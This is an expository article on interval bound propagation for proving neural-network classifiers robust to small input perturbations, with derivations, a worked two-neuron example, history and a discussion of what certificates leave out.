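# Interval bound propagation through neural networks in centre and radius form

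## What does it mean to bound a network's output?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on a neural network's outputs when its input may vary within a known range. Working from the first layer to the last, it finds an interval for every value in the network and represents each interval by its midpoint and half-width. Researchers use these limits mainly to prove that small changes to an image cannot change the label a classifier gives it. Such a proof covers every change within the permitted size, including those that nobody has tested.

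### The network, the box and the margin

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of simple functions. It starts from a vector of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), and each layer turns one vector into the next. An affine layer multiplies its input z by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b, which gives Wz + b. Training sets the weights and biases. An activation function then acts on each entry separately. The usual choice in this field is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The last layer outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

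Networks of this kind can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs that differ from them by amounts a person would hardly notice. Inputs that cause such failures are called adversarial examples. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training misclassified 0.65% of the unaltered test images. When an attack could shift every pixel by up to 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the error rate rose to 27.72%, and with shifts of up to 0.2 it reached 99.57%.

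A proof about such changes must specify which changes it covers. Work on IBP nearly always uses the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε (read "ell-infinity"), the set of all inputs whose every coordinate lies within ε of the original input x₀. This set is a box, because each pixel i can take any value from x₀ᵢ − ε to x₀ᵢ + ε independently of the other pixels. For small colour photographs, a common choice of ε is 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 8-bit brightness scale. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so its box has 784 dimensions and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Checking every corner is infeasible, and it would not be enough, because the worst input may not be at a corner.

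The quantity to watch over this box is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. With ten digits there are nine margins, and the prediction is correct when all nine are positive. The verification problem asks whether they stay positive everywhere in the box:

z_correct(x) − z_y(x) > 0 for every x in the box and every class y other than the correct one.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) add a final affine layer that outputs the margins. The task is then to show that no output of the extended network is negative. A margin of zero is a tie, which they count as correct. Gowal and colleagues first state the problem for any linear condition on the scores, then restrict themselves to robustness inside the ℓ∞ ball.

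### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The obvious way to test a network's robustness is to attack it, and the standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at some point in the box and uses the gradient to move each pixel a small step in the direction that makes a mistake more likely. It then clips any pixel that has left its interval back to the edge. After a fixed number of steps, it can start again from another random point. If PGD finds an input that the network misclassifies, the network is not robust in that box. If it finds none, either the network is robust there or the search missed such an input.

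*Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the 2019 conference version of the same work by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, gives an example using a small convolutional network that seemed robust and an image of an eight, with ε = 0.1. The network still classified the image as an eight under the worst perturbation that PGD found in 200 steps with 10 random restarts. A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver, which in effect searches the whole box, found another permitted perturbation that made the network classify the image as a two, so an evaluation by PGD alone would have counted this image as safe when it was not.

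It is harder to determine how often this happens over a whole test set. Gowal and colleagues report a PGD error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies under attack, and a verified error, the share that it misclassifies or for which the verifier could not prove robustness. For their own MNIST network at ε = 0.3, these are 6.12% and 8.05%. The difference is 193 of the 10,000 test images, for which PGD found no counterexample and the verifier produced no proof, in some cases because a counterexample exists and in others perhaps because time ran out. For an earlier network by Xiao and colleagues, the two errors are 7.95% and 19.32%. For each network, the true error under the worst possible attack lies between the two figures, but PGD cannot be used to determine where.

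History also gives a reason to distrust failed attacks as evidence of robustness, because earlier defences passed the tests of their day and were then broken by new attacks. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Position*, a paper on the limits of certified robustness. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, made the early single-step attacks less effective, so attackers moved to attacks with many steps. Defenders answered with defensive distillation, and attackers then broke that too.

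### Sound bounds and the verdicts they allow

A verifier based on interval bound propagation computes a number L and guarantees that the margin is at least L everywhere in the box, without searching for the worst input. Bounds are sound when they contain every value the network can take over the box. Sound bounds can still be too loose to be useful. For example, a lower bound of minus one million is sound for almost any network.

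A lower bound L on a margin is sound if L ≤ m, where m is the true smallest value of that margin over the box. If L is positive for every other class, then so is m, and the network gives the correct label on every input in the box, so no attack that stays inside the box can succeed. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes IBP as a way to obtain sound lower bounds on the vector of score differences.

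A negative L does not settle whether the network is robust. Suppose the verifier computes L = −0.3. The true minimum may be 0.4, in which case the network is robust but the bound is too loose to prove it, or it may be −0.1, in which case an adversarial example exists. Only a tighter bound or a counterexample can distinguish these cases.

Szász and colleagues therefore let a verifier answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. They point out that a program that runs PGD and returns "true" after every failed search is complete, since it can never find a counterexample where none exists. It is also unsound, because the search can miss a counterexample that does exist, as the misread eight illustrates. IBP is sound because its "true" answers are proofs, but it may return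 "unknown" for a robust network, so the literature calls it incomplete.

An exact verifier always settles the question, given enough time. Some exact verifiers translate the network into a mixed-integer program (MIP) or a logical satisfiability problem and pass it to a general solver. Others use branch and bound, which repeatedly splits the problem into smaller ones until a bound that is quick to compute is enough to settle each piece. One way to split is to assume that a certain ReLU's input is positive in one branch and negative in the other. The number of pieces can become too large to handle. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

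In practice, the amount of computation needed depends heavily on the network. Gowal and colleagues ran a commercial MIP solver for up to ten minutes per image, tried a coarser linear program if the time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. On one small MNIST network, the solver timed out on 3 of 10,000 images at ε = 0.1 and on 58 at ε = 0.3. A complete solver was too slow for a network with 1.8 million hidden units for reduced ImageNet photographs, so they had to rely on box bounds alone. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

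Exact verification has since become much stronger, though it still times out on some problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call the verification of neural networks an open problem despite years of effort. The best tools in the competition run on graphics processors and combine branch and bound with linear relaxation, which encloses each activation function between straight lines. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. One benchmark has 60 robustness questions about six convolutional networks, and its designers drew 18 of them from questions that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

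The competition's scoring rules suggest how highly the field values soundness. A proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150. But a program can have bugs even when the method it implements is sound. Ladner and colleagues list eight of the thirteen tools with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, ranging from one case for the winner to 955 for a tool still in early development.

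### From rounding errors to trained networks

Computing with intervals comes from numerical analysis, where the concern was rounding error. Teruo Sunaga developed the idea in his 1956 master's thesis at the University of Tokyo and published it in *Theory of an interval algebra and its application to numerical analysis* (Sunaga, 1958), which defines arithmetic on intervals instead of single numbers. He added directed rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up so that the computed interval always contains the exact result. Anguelov and Markov (2018) report in *60th Anniversary of the Seminal Paper on Interval Analysis and Computations*, based on a private communication, that Sunaga's paper soon reached the American numerical analyst George Forsythe and his doctoral student Ramon Moore. Moore developed the methods further in his 1962 Stanford dissertation, and his book *Interval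 Analysis* (1966) drew many others into the field.

From there, the idea reached neural networks through the analysis of computer programs. In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation, a theory of how to run a program on a description of a whole set of inputs at once, so that the result covers everything the program could do on any of them. One interval per variable is among the simplest such descriptions. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) applied the theory to neural networks to certify local robustness, the property that all inputs near a given one receive the same label. In *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019) credit that work with making it possible to verify much larger networks than before.

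Two papers from 2018 then used the bounds to train networks as well as check them. In this approach, called certified training, the loss is computed on the network's output bounds so that a verifier can certify the network afterwards. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, trained networks with bounds from several kinds of abstraction, which trade precision against speed in different ways. Gowal and colleagues used only the simplest of these, the box, and adapted the loss and the training schedule to it. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), IBP, the box method, is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training.

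### What a certificate leaves out

A robustness certificate applies to one network on one box of inputs, so it does not cover changes that move an input outside that box. Shifting a white digit on a black background sideways by one pixel can change pixels along its edges from near 0 to near 1, far more than ε = 0.1, although a reader sees the same digit. Cullen and colleagues make this point about rotations and translations in general.

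Whether a change to an MNIST image stays inside the box of radius ε depends on how the change is spread across the pixels, not only on its Euclidean length. The corners of the box are 28ε from its centre (28 is the square root of 784, the number of pixels), yet a change only slightly longer than ε leaves the box if it all falls on a single pixel. A certificate for the box can therefore rule out an attack that changes every pixel slightly without ruling out one that changes a few pixels a lot.

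On a test set the correct class is known, and verified error counts every misclassified image as a failure. In use, the correct class is unknown, so a verifier can only prove that the predicted class stays the same throughout the box. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with another predicted class, and that the prediction at the centre may be wrong. An image that someone has already manipulated can therefore receive a certificate for its false label. A classifier that gives every input the same class would receive certificates everywhere and be nearly useless. This problem does not affect published verified error rates, but it means that a certificate on a new input does not show that the input is clean.

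Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to lead users to neglect other safeguards. They argue for this prediction but don't measure whether users behave this way. They also give a more technical warning that certificates can help an attacker, because anyone who can see them learns which regions contain no adversarial examples and can search elsewhere.

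The last gap is that verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, whereas deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, where the result of a sum can depend on the precision and on the order of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Szász and colleagues built neurons around such sums and hid them in an MNIST network as switches. The altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other, and every verifier they tried missed the switch. They prove that interval arithmetic does bound the deployed network's output if it uses the same order of operations and the same rounding as that network, but many deployments do not fix the order. Because the switches were added deliberately, the experiment does not estimate how often rounding alone would invalidate an unaltered network's certificate.

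## How does a box pass through a weight matrix, and why do absolute weights appear?

A feed-forward network usually starts with an affine layer, z = Wx + b, whose input may lie anywhere in a box. IBP computes the smallest and largest value of each coordinate of z. For an affine layer, two short formulas give these limits exactly.

### Deriving the rule

Take a single neuron first, which corresponds to one row of W. With weights w₁, …, wₙ and bias b, it computes z = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b, where Σ means the sum over all input coordinates j. Write each coordinate as its centre plus a deviation, xⱼ = cⱼ + dⱼ, where dⱼ can be any number from −rⱼ to rⱼ. Then

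z = (Σ wⱼcⱼ + b) + Σ wⱼdⱼ.

The part in brackets is constant, so only the last sum varies. The deviations in a box can be chosen independently, so the sum is largest when every term is largest. If wⱼ is positive, the term is largest at dⱼ = rⱼ, where it equals wⱼrⱼ. If wⱼ is negative, the term is largest at dⱼ = −rⱼ, where it equals −wⱼrⱼ. Both values equal |wⱼ|rⱼ. The absolute value appears because each deviation can take the same sign as its weight.

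The largest value of the sum is thus Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ, which it reaches at dⱼ = sign(wⱼ)rⱼ. Reversing every deviation gives the smallest value, −Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ. Doing this for every row of the matrix gives the rule for the whole layer:

new centre = Wc + b

new radius = |W|r

The bias does not affect the radius because it moves both limits by the same amount. The sign of a weight affects the centre but not the radius. Flipping the sign changes which end of the input interval produces the maximum, but the output interval keeps the same width. For example, if x lies in [2, 4], then 3x lies in [6, 12] and −3x lies in [−12, −6]. The centres are 9 and −9, and both intervals have radius 3.

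The new radius does not depend on the old centre. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives the first-layer bounds as Wx ± ε|W|**1** + b when every pixel has the same radius ε. **1** is a vector of ones, so |W|**1** adds up the absolute weights in each row. A program can compute these sums once and reuse them for every image.

The radii can differ from pixel to pixel. A black MNIST pixel has brightness 0 and cannot get darker, so with ε = 0.1 its values range from 0 to 0.1, and its centre and radius are both 0.05. Using the full interval from −0.1 to 0.1 is still sound, since it only adds inputs that are not valid images. The rule assumes that the weights are known numbers. If they are uncertain too, the new radius also depends on the centre.

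### The same rule written with lower and upper limits

Many papers state the rule in terms of a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each coordinate. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, split the matrix into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻, which does the same for the negative weights. The new limits are

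l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A positive weight carries a lower limit to a lower limit, whereas a negative weight turns an upper limit into a lower one.

The endpoint and centre-radius forms agree because W⁺ + W⁻ = W and W⁺ − W⁻ = |W|. Half the sum of u′ and l′ is W(u + l)/2 + b, which is Wc + b. Half their difference is (W⁺ − W⁻)(u − l)/2, which is |W|r. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) goes through the same algebra for a single neuron and notes that computing the bounds takes only two inner products, one with the weights and one with their absolute values.

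The endpoint version needs four matrix products, while the centre and radius version needs two. For a layer from 784 pixels to 100 neurons, one product takes 78,400 multiplications, so the totals are 313,600 and 156,800. The endpoint total includes multiplications by the many zeros in W⁺ and W⁻, because ordinary matrix routines don't skip them.

An activation function such as ReLU is easier to apply to the limits than to the centre and radius, so a program that uses the faster centre and radius form for the matrix product has to convert back and forth. Gowal and colleagues accept this because each conversion takes only a few operations per neuron, while a matrix product takes one multiplication per weight.

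### Convolutions

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over the image and compute a weighted sum at each position. This is still an affine map, whose matrix has one row per output position, with the kernel weights in the columns of the pixels they multiply and zeros elsewhere. Taking absolute values in that matrix is the same as taking them in the kernel, so a program doesn't need to build the matrix. It runs the ordinary convolution on the centres and a second convolution on the radii that uses the absolute values of the kernel weights and no bias.

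For example, the kernel (−1, 2, −1) responds to sudden changes in brightness along a row of pixels. Where every pixel is 0.5, the output is −0.5 + 1 − 0.5 = 0. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the radius is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.4, and the output lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. The output reaches 0.4 when the middle pixel rises to 0.6 and both neighbours fall to 0.4. At the edge of an image, networks often fill in the missing neighbour with a zero. That zero is fixed, so its radius is 0 and the output's radius there falls to 0.3.

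### A small network to calculate with

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, and it is small enough to check every bound by hand. Its first weight matrix is W₁ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], with zero bias, so

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

ReLU then gives h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂). The correct class scores 2h₁ + h₂ and the other class scores h₁ + 0.5. The margin is the difference, h₁ + h₂ − 0.5.

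The input is (1, 0). Without perturbation, z₁ and z₂ are both 1, the two scores are 3 and 1.5, and the margin is 1.5, so the prediction is correct.

If each input can change by up to ε = 0.6, the input box has centre (1, 0) and radius (0.6, 0.6). Multiplying the centre by W₁ gives (1, 1). All four entries of |W₁| are 1, so both neurons have radius 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and interval [−0.2, 2.2].

The endpoint form gives the same result. The input x₁ lies in [0.4, 1.6] and x₂ in [−0.6, 0.6]. The smallest z₁ is the sum of the two lower limits, 0.4 + (−0.6) = −0.2, and the largest is the sum of the two upper limits, 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. For z₂ the second weight is negative, so the smallest value is the lower limit of x₁ minus the upper limit of x₂, 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the largest is the upper limit of x₁ minus the lower limit of x₂, 1.6 − (−0.6) = 2.2.

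### What is exact about the result

Each of these four limits is a value that the neuron really takes for some input in the box. The four corners of the input box are enough to show this:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −0.6) | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| (1.6, −0.6) | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| (1.6, 0.6) | 2.2 | 1.0 |

For a single affine layer, IBP finds the smallest box that contains all the outputs, so its tightness ratio is 1. Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove this for any fixed matrix, in exact real arithmetic, in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*.

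However, the box also contains points that the layer cannot produce. One is the corner (−0.2, −0.2), where both neurons are at their lower limits. Adding the equations for z₁ and z₂ gives 2x₁ = −0.4, so x₁ would have to be −0.2, but the smallest x₁ in the input box is 0.4. The two minima cannot occur together because, as the table shows, neuron 1 reaches its minimum at x₂ = −0.6 and neuron 2 at x₂ = 0.6. In general, two neurons can reach their lower limits together only if no varying input has a positive weight in one row and a negative weight in the other.

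The reachable outputs form a square rotated by 45° relative to the box, with the four points in the table as its corners. This square touches each side of the box at one point and reaches none of the box's corners. Its area is 2.88 and the box's area is 2.4 × 2.4 = 5.76, so half of the box is unreachable.

The mismatch is even greater when there are more outputs than inputs. For example, three neurons fed by two inputs produce a flat sheet of points with no volume, while the box around it usually has some.

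W₁ makes this a bad case. Apart from a reflection, it turns the input square by 45 degrees and stretches it by √2. If a square of radius r turns by an angle θ, the upright box around it has radius r(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals √2 r. So the radius grows from 0.6 to 1.2 by a factor of √2 from the stretch and another √2 from fitting an upright box around the tilted square.

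The second factor matters only for quantities that depend on both z₁ and z₂. For instance, z₁ + z₂ equals 2x₁, which ranges over [0.8, 3.2], but the box allows values from −0.4 to 4.4. Later layers compute such combinations, so the losses accumulate over several layers. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again (2024)* calls this the wrapping effect, a term from the study of dynamical systems.

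### Linear classifiers and the ℓ1 norm

A linear classifier has no hidden layers, so one application of the rule settles whether it is robust. Its margin is w·x + b, where w is the weight vector of the correct class minus that of the other class, and b is the difference of their biases. This is a single neuron. If every input coordinate can change by up to ε, its radius is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the ℓ1 norm of w, written ‖w‖₁, and therefore

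worst-case margin = clean margin − ε‖w‖₁.

The worst perturbation lowers every coordinate with a positive weight by ε and raises every coordinate with a negative weight by ε. Because this perturbation lies in the box, the formula is exact, and a negative result means that an adversarial example exists. Dividing the clean margin by ‖w‖₁ gives the largest ε up to which no perturbation in the box changes the classifier's prediction. With more than two classes, the same condition must hold for each wrong class, as Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) explain in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*.

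Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this formula in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a weight vector has n entries, one per pixel, with average absolute value m, then changing each pixel by at most ε can shift the score by up to εmn. For fixed ε and m, this shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

For an image of 784 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case shift is 0.784. Random noise usually causes a much smaller shift because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. If each pixel changes by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the standard deviation of the shift is about 0.016, nearly fifty times smaller. A classifier can therefore seem stable under noise and still fail against an attacker who knows the weights.

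Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier, a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the images after the worst-case perturbation with ε = 0.25.

At a much smaller ε, a linear classifier can keep most of its accuracy. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) certified a linear classifier of 8 × 8 digit images at ε = 0.02 in *TorchLean*, a framework for neural networks in the proof checker Lean. The classifier labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 of them. Separate bounds on the ten scores can fail to certify some robust images, all of which a bound on the margin would certify.

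Goodfellow and colleagues also use the formula for training, replacing the clean margin in the loss with the worst-case margin. They compare this with ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. In their version, the norm reduces the margin inside the loss, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a large margin, whereas weight decay continues to shrink the weights.

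They add that weight decay is even more pessimistic with several classes, because it treats each class's score as if an attacker could shift it independently. Usually no single perturbation is the worst one for all the scores. The small network's box has an unreachable corner for the same reason.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes (2026)* applies the worst-case margin to a support vector machine, which finds the shortest weight vector that gives every training point a margin of at least 1. In one example, two training points of the same class are at (½, ¼) and (½, ½), and each coordinate can change by up to ¼. The solution is w = (4, 0), which gives both points a clean margin of 2 and a worst-case margin of 2 − ¼ × 4 = 1. The second weight is zero because an attacker can reduce the first point's second coordinate from ¼ to zero, so putting weight on that coordinate would not raise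 the point's worst-case margin.

The ℓ1 norm appears because the allowed perturbations form a box. If the limit were instead on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the allowed inputs would form a ball of radius ε. The worst perturbation would then point directly against w and lower the margin by ε‖w‖₂, where the ℓ2 norm ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared weights.

For the same ε, the ℓ2 ball lies inside the box, so its worst-case shift in the score is never larger. How much smaller it is depends on how evenly the weights are spread. If only one weight is non-zero, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are equal. If all n weights have the same size, the ℓ1 norm is √n times the ℓ2 norm, which is 28 times for an MNIST image. In the example with weights of size 0.01, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1 shifts the score by at most 0.028.

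Steunou and colleagues base a defence on this difference. They first compress each image with a linear map that has many zero weights, and they argue that this lowers both norms and so increases the certified radius. But the radius is the margin divided by the norm, and removing weights can also reduce the margin, so the radius may not increase. In their experiments, a small nonlinear network lost accuracy more slowly under attack with the sparse map than with an ordinary one, although the certificates apply only to linear classifiers.

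IBP can also start from a Euclidean ball. Lyu and colleagues give the first-layer bounds for a ball, where each neuron's radius is ε times the ℓ2 norm of its weight row. In the small network both rows of W₁ have length √2, so with ε = 0.6 the radius is about 0.85, instead of 1.2 for the box. Both neurons then have the interval [0.15, 1.85], which stays above zero. From the second layer on, the calculation uses boxes as before.

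## How do the bounds travel through the rest of the network to a verdict?

An affine layer multiplies the centre of a box by W and its radius by |W|. Other layers have their own rules. IBP applies the rules layer by layer until it has bounds on the margins, and the signs of the lower bounds determine the verdict.

### The full algorithm

For a chain of affine layers and activation functions, an input x₀ and a perturbation size ε, the calculation runs as follows.

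1. For every input coordinate, take the interval from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε, cut off any part outside the valid range, and record the centre c and radius r of what remains.
2. At an affine layer, replace c by Wc + b and r by |W|r.
3. At an activation function, compute the limits l = c − r and u = c + r. Find the smallest and largest values of the function between them. The new centre is half their sum and the new radius is half their difference.
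4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to and including the last hidden activation.
5. For each wrong class, subtract its row of the last weight matrix from the correct class's row, and its bias from the correct class's bias. With the resulting weights w and bias β, the lower limit of the margin is w·c + β − Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ.
6. If this limit is positive for every wrong class, return "true". Otherwise return "unknown".

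Each rule produces a box that contains every output the layer can give for inputs in the previous box. The first box contains all permitted inputs, so the second contains every value the first layer can take on those inputs, and so on through to the margins.

A negative upper limit on a margin also decides the verdict, because the network then misclassifies every input in the box. An ordinary run on x₀ would already show a misclassification, so upper limits are of little use at the end of the algorithm.

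### Activation functions

ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease, so the smallest input gives the smallest output and the largest input gives the largest. IBP therefore only has to apply the function to the endpoints, l and u. For example, the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the interval [−0.2, 2.2] into about [0.45, 0.90], which has centre 0.675. The program needs the endpoints here because the sigmoid is curved, so applying it to the old centre, 1, would give 0.73 instead of 0.675.

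With ReLU, an active neuron keeps its centre and radius, and a dead neuron gets zero for both. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, and its interval becomes [0, u]. Its new centre and radius are both u/2, or (c + r)/2. ReLU cuts a length |l| off the lower end of the interval, so the centre moves up by |l|/2 and the radius shrinks by the same amount.

The effect of ReLU depends on where zero falls in the interval. For [−0.2, 2.2], the centre moves from 1 to 1.1 and the radius falls from 1.2 to 1.1. For [−2, 0.2], the radius falls from 1.1 to 0.1.

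After an unstable neuron, the centres usually differ from the network's values on the clean input. In the small network, both hidden neurons output 1 on the clean input (1, 0), but their intervals have centre 1.1. The output centres therefore do not give the clean prediction, which needs a separate run.

Some newer activation functions dip below zero before they rise. SiLU is x multiplied by the sigmoid of x, and GELU is x multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Evaluating these functions only at the endpoints of an interval can give unsound bounds. On [−3, 1], SiLU equals −0.142 at the left end and 0.731 at the right end, but in between it falls to −0.278.

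The exact range is still easy to find when the function has a single dip. The largest value is always at an endpoint. The smallest value is at the bottom of the dip if the interval contains it, and otherwise at an endpoint. For SiLU, the bottom is at x = −1.2785, according to *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (2021), so SiLU's range on [−3, 1] is [−0.278, 0.731].

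This shortcut requires proof that there is only one dip. Xie and Alanwar prove this for SiLU by writing its slope as σ(x)k(x), where σ is the sigmoid and k(x) = 1 + xσ(−x). The sigmoid is always positive, so the slope has the same sign as k. For negative x, k increases steadily from −∞ to 1, and for x ≥ 0 it is at least 1, so it crosses zero exactly once.

For GELU, the argument can use its curvature. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) notes that GELU is convex between −√2 and √2 and concave outside that range. Its slope therefore starts close to 0 far to the left, decreases until −√2, increases through zero to a positive value at √2, and then declines towards 1 without becoming negative. The slope crosses zero once, near x = −0.75, where GELU is about −0.17.

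*Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* has a more general rule for functions that fall to a minimum, rise to a maximum and fall again. The slope of SiLU has this shape, with its minimum at −2.3994 and its maximum at 2.3994. Bounds on slopes help bound a network's derivatives, but IBP needs only the function's own values.

### Normalisation, pooling and branches

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's value by a mean and variance, which come from the current batch of examples during training and are fixed at test time. At test time the layer therefore computes y = a(x − m) + β with known constants a, m and β. This is an affine layer with a diagonal weight matrix, so the centre becomes a(c − m) + β and the radius becomes |a|r. A program can also multiply the constants into the preceding weight matrix, which saves a step without changing the bounds.

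George and colleagues list confusing training mode with test mode among the common bugs that can change the property a verifier checks without causing an error. The result is still a certificate, but for a different function from the one in use.

Average pooling replaces a group of values with their mean, so the new centre is the mean of the centres and the new radius is the mean of the radii. Max pooling takes the largest value in the group. Raising an input never lowers the maximum, so the new lower limit is the largest of the lower limits and the new upper limit is the largest of the upper limits. For example, [0, 2] and [1, 1.5] give [1, 2].

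Some networks also multiply two computed values. If the two can vary independently, the product is smallest and largest when each factor is at one of its endpoints, so the four products of endpoints give the bounds. When one factor is never negative, Xie and Alanwar use a shorter version that chooses which endpoints to multiply from the signs of the other factor's endpoints.

A residual network has connections that skip some layers. It computes x + f(x), where f stands for the skipped layers, and IBP adds the centres and the radii of the two terms. The result is exact if the terms vary independently, but both depend on x.

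The simplest case is x − x, which is always zero. If x has centre c and radius r, IBP gives x − x centre 0 and radius r + r = 2r. The interval for each term is correct, but IBP does not track that both terms have the same value, so it allows for the first x being at its upper limit while the second is at its lower limit. This is the dependency problem in interval arithmetic.

IBP can still be exact when terms share an input. For x + x, it also gives radius 2r, which is exact because both terms reach their maximum together. In a residual block, the bound is loose to the extent that the branches' outputs change in opposite directions as the input changes. If f(x) = −x/2 and x lies in [−1, 1], the block x + f(x) outputs values in [−0.5, 0.5], but IBP gives [−1.5, 1.5].

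The bounds also depend on how the program writes the formula. If f is affine, with matrix W and bias b, the block can be written as a single affine layer with matrix I + W and the same bias, where I is the identity matrix. Applying the affine rule once then gives the exact range of each output over the incoming box. The block cannot be rewritten this way if f contains a ReLU with unstable neurons.

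### The verdict on the small network

The example network has hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ and a margin of h₁ + h₂ − 0.5. The calculation below uses ε = 0.6.

| Stage | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) | [0.4, 1.6] and [−0.6, 0.6] |
| After W₁ | (1, 1) | (1.2, 1.2) | [−0.2, 2.2] for both |
| After ReLU | (1.1, 1.1) | (1.1, 1.1) | [0, 2.2] for both |
| Margin | 1.7 | 2.2 | [−0.5, 3.9] |

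The lower limit is negative, so IBP returns "unknown". The network is actually robust in this box, since its margin never falls below 0.3. The margin could reach −0.5 only if both hidden neurons were zero at once, and no permitted input makes that happen.

At ε = 0.2 the same calculation succeeds. Both neurons have the interval [0.6, 1.4] and stay active. The margin has centre 1.5 and radius 0.8, which gives [0.7, 2.3]. As long as both neurons are active, the margin's lower limit is 1.5 − 4ε, so IBP can certify this input for any ε below 0.375.

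### Merging the last layer with the margin

Step 5 computes the margin directly from the last hidden layer. This can give a much tighter bound than bounding each class's score first and then comparing the two intervals.

In the small network, the correct class scores 2h₁ + h₂ and the other class scores h₁ + 0.5. With both hidden neurons in [0, 2.2], the first score lies in [0, 6.6] and the second in [0.5, 2.7]. The lower limit of the margin is 0 − 2.7 = −2.7, compared with −0.5 for the merged calculation. The bound of −2.7 requires h₁ to be 0 in the first score and 2.2 in the second, which is the x − x problem again. Merging avoids this by subtracting the weights before computing any interval, so 2h₁ − h₁ becomes h₁.

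For score weights aⱼ and bⱼ, the separate method gives the margin a radius of Σ (|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|)rⱼ, and the merged method gives Σ |aⱼ − bⱼ|rⱼ. The merged radius is never larger, and it is smaller whenever a hidden neuron with a non-zero radius has weights of the same sign in both scores. Each such neuron adds twice the smaller absolute weight times its radius to the difference. In the example, h₁ has weights 2 and 1 and radius 1.1, so the difference is 2 × 1 × 1.1 = 2.2, which is the gap between −0.5 and −2.7.

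Gowal and colleagues call this step eliding the last layer and justify it for any linear condition on the scores. The box around the scores contains every score vector that the last layer can produce from the hidden box, and usually others that it cannot. Minimising the margin over this larger set gives the same value or a lower one. Merging restricts the minimisation to the vectors that the layer can produce. The minimisation remains simple because a linear function of an affine layer's output is a linear function of its input.

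In their experiments, merging gave a small but consistent improvement, mainly for networks with limited capacity. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, training with merged bounds lowered the median verified error from 25.67% to 24.94% for their small network and from 16.39% to 16.33% for their large one. With a different loss function, the small network improved more, from 30.09% to 26.21%. They evaluated all of these networks with merged bounds, so the differences reflect only how merging changed the training, not how much it tightens the bounds on a fixed network.

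More recent work keeps this approach: *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* defines the certified loss on bounds for the score differences.

### Rounding

These rules assume exact arithmetic, but a program normally rounds each result to the nearest available number, so a computed lower limit can be above the true one. For example, a program that kept only two decimals would round a lower limit of −0.004 to zero, and a verifier that accepts ties would count this as a proof.

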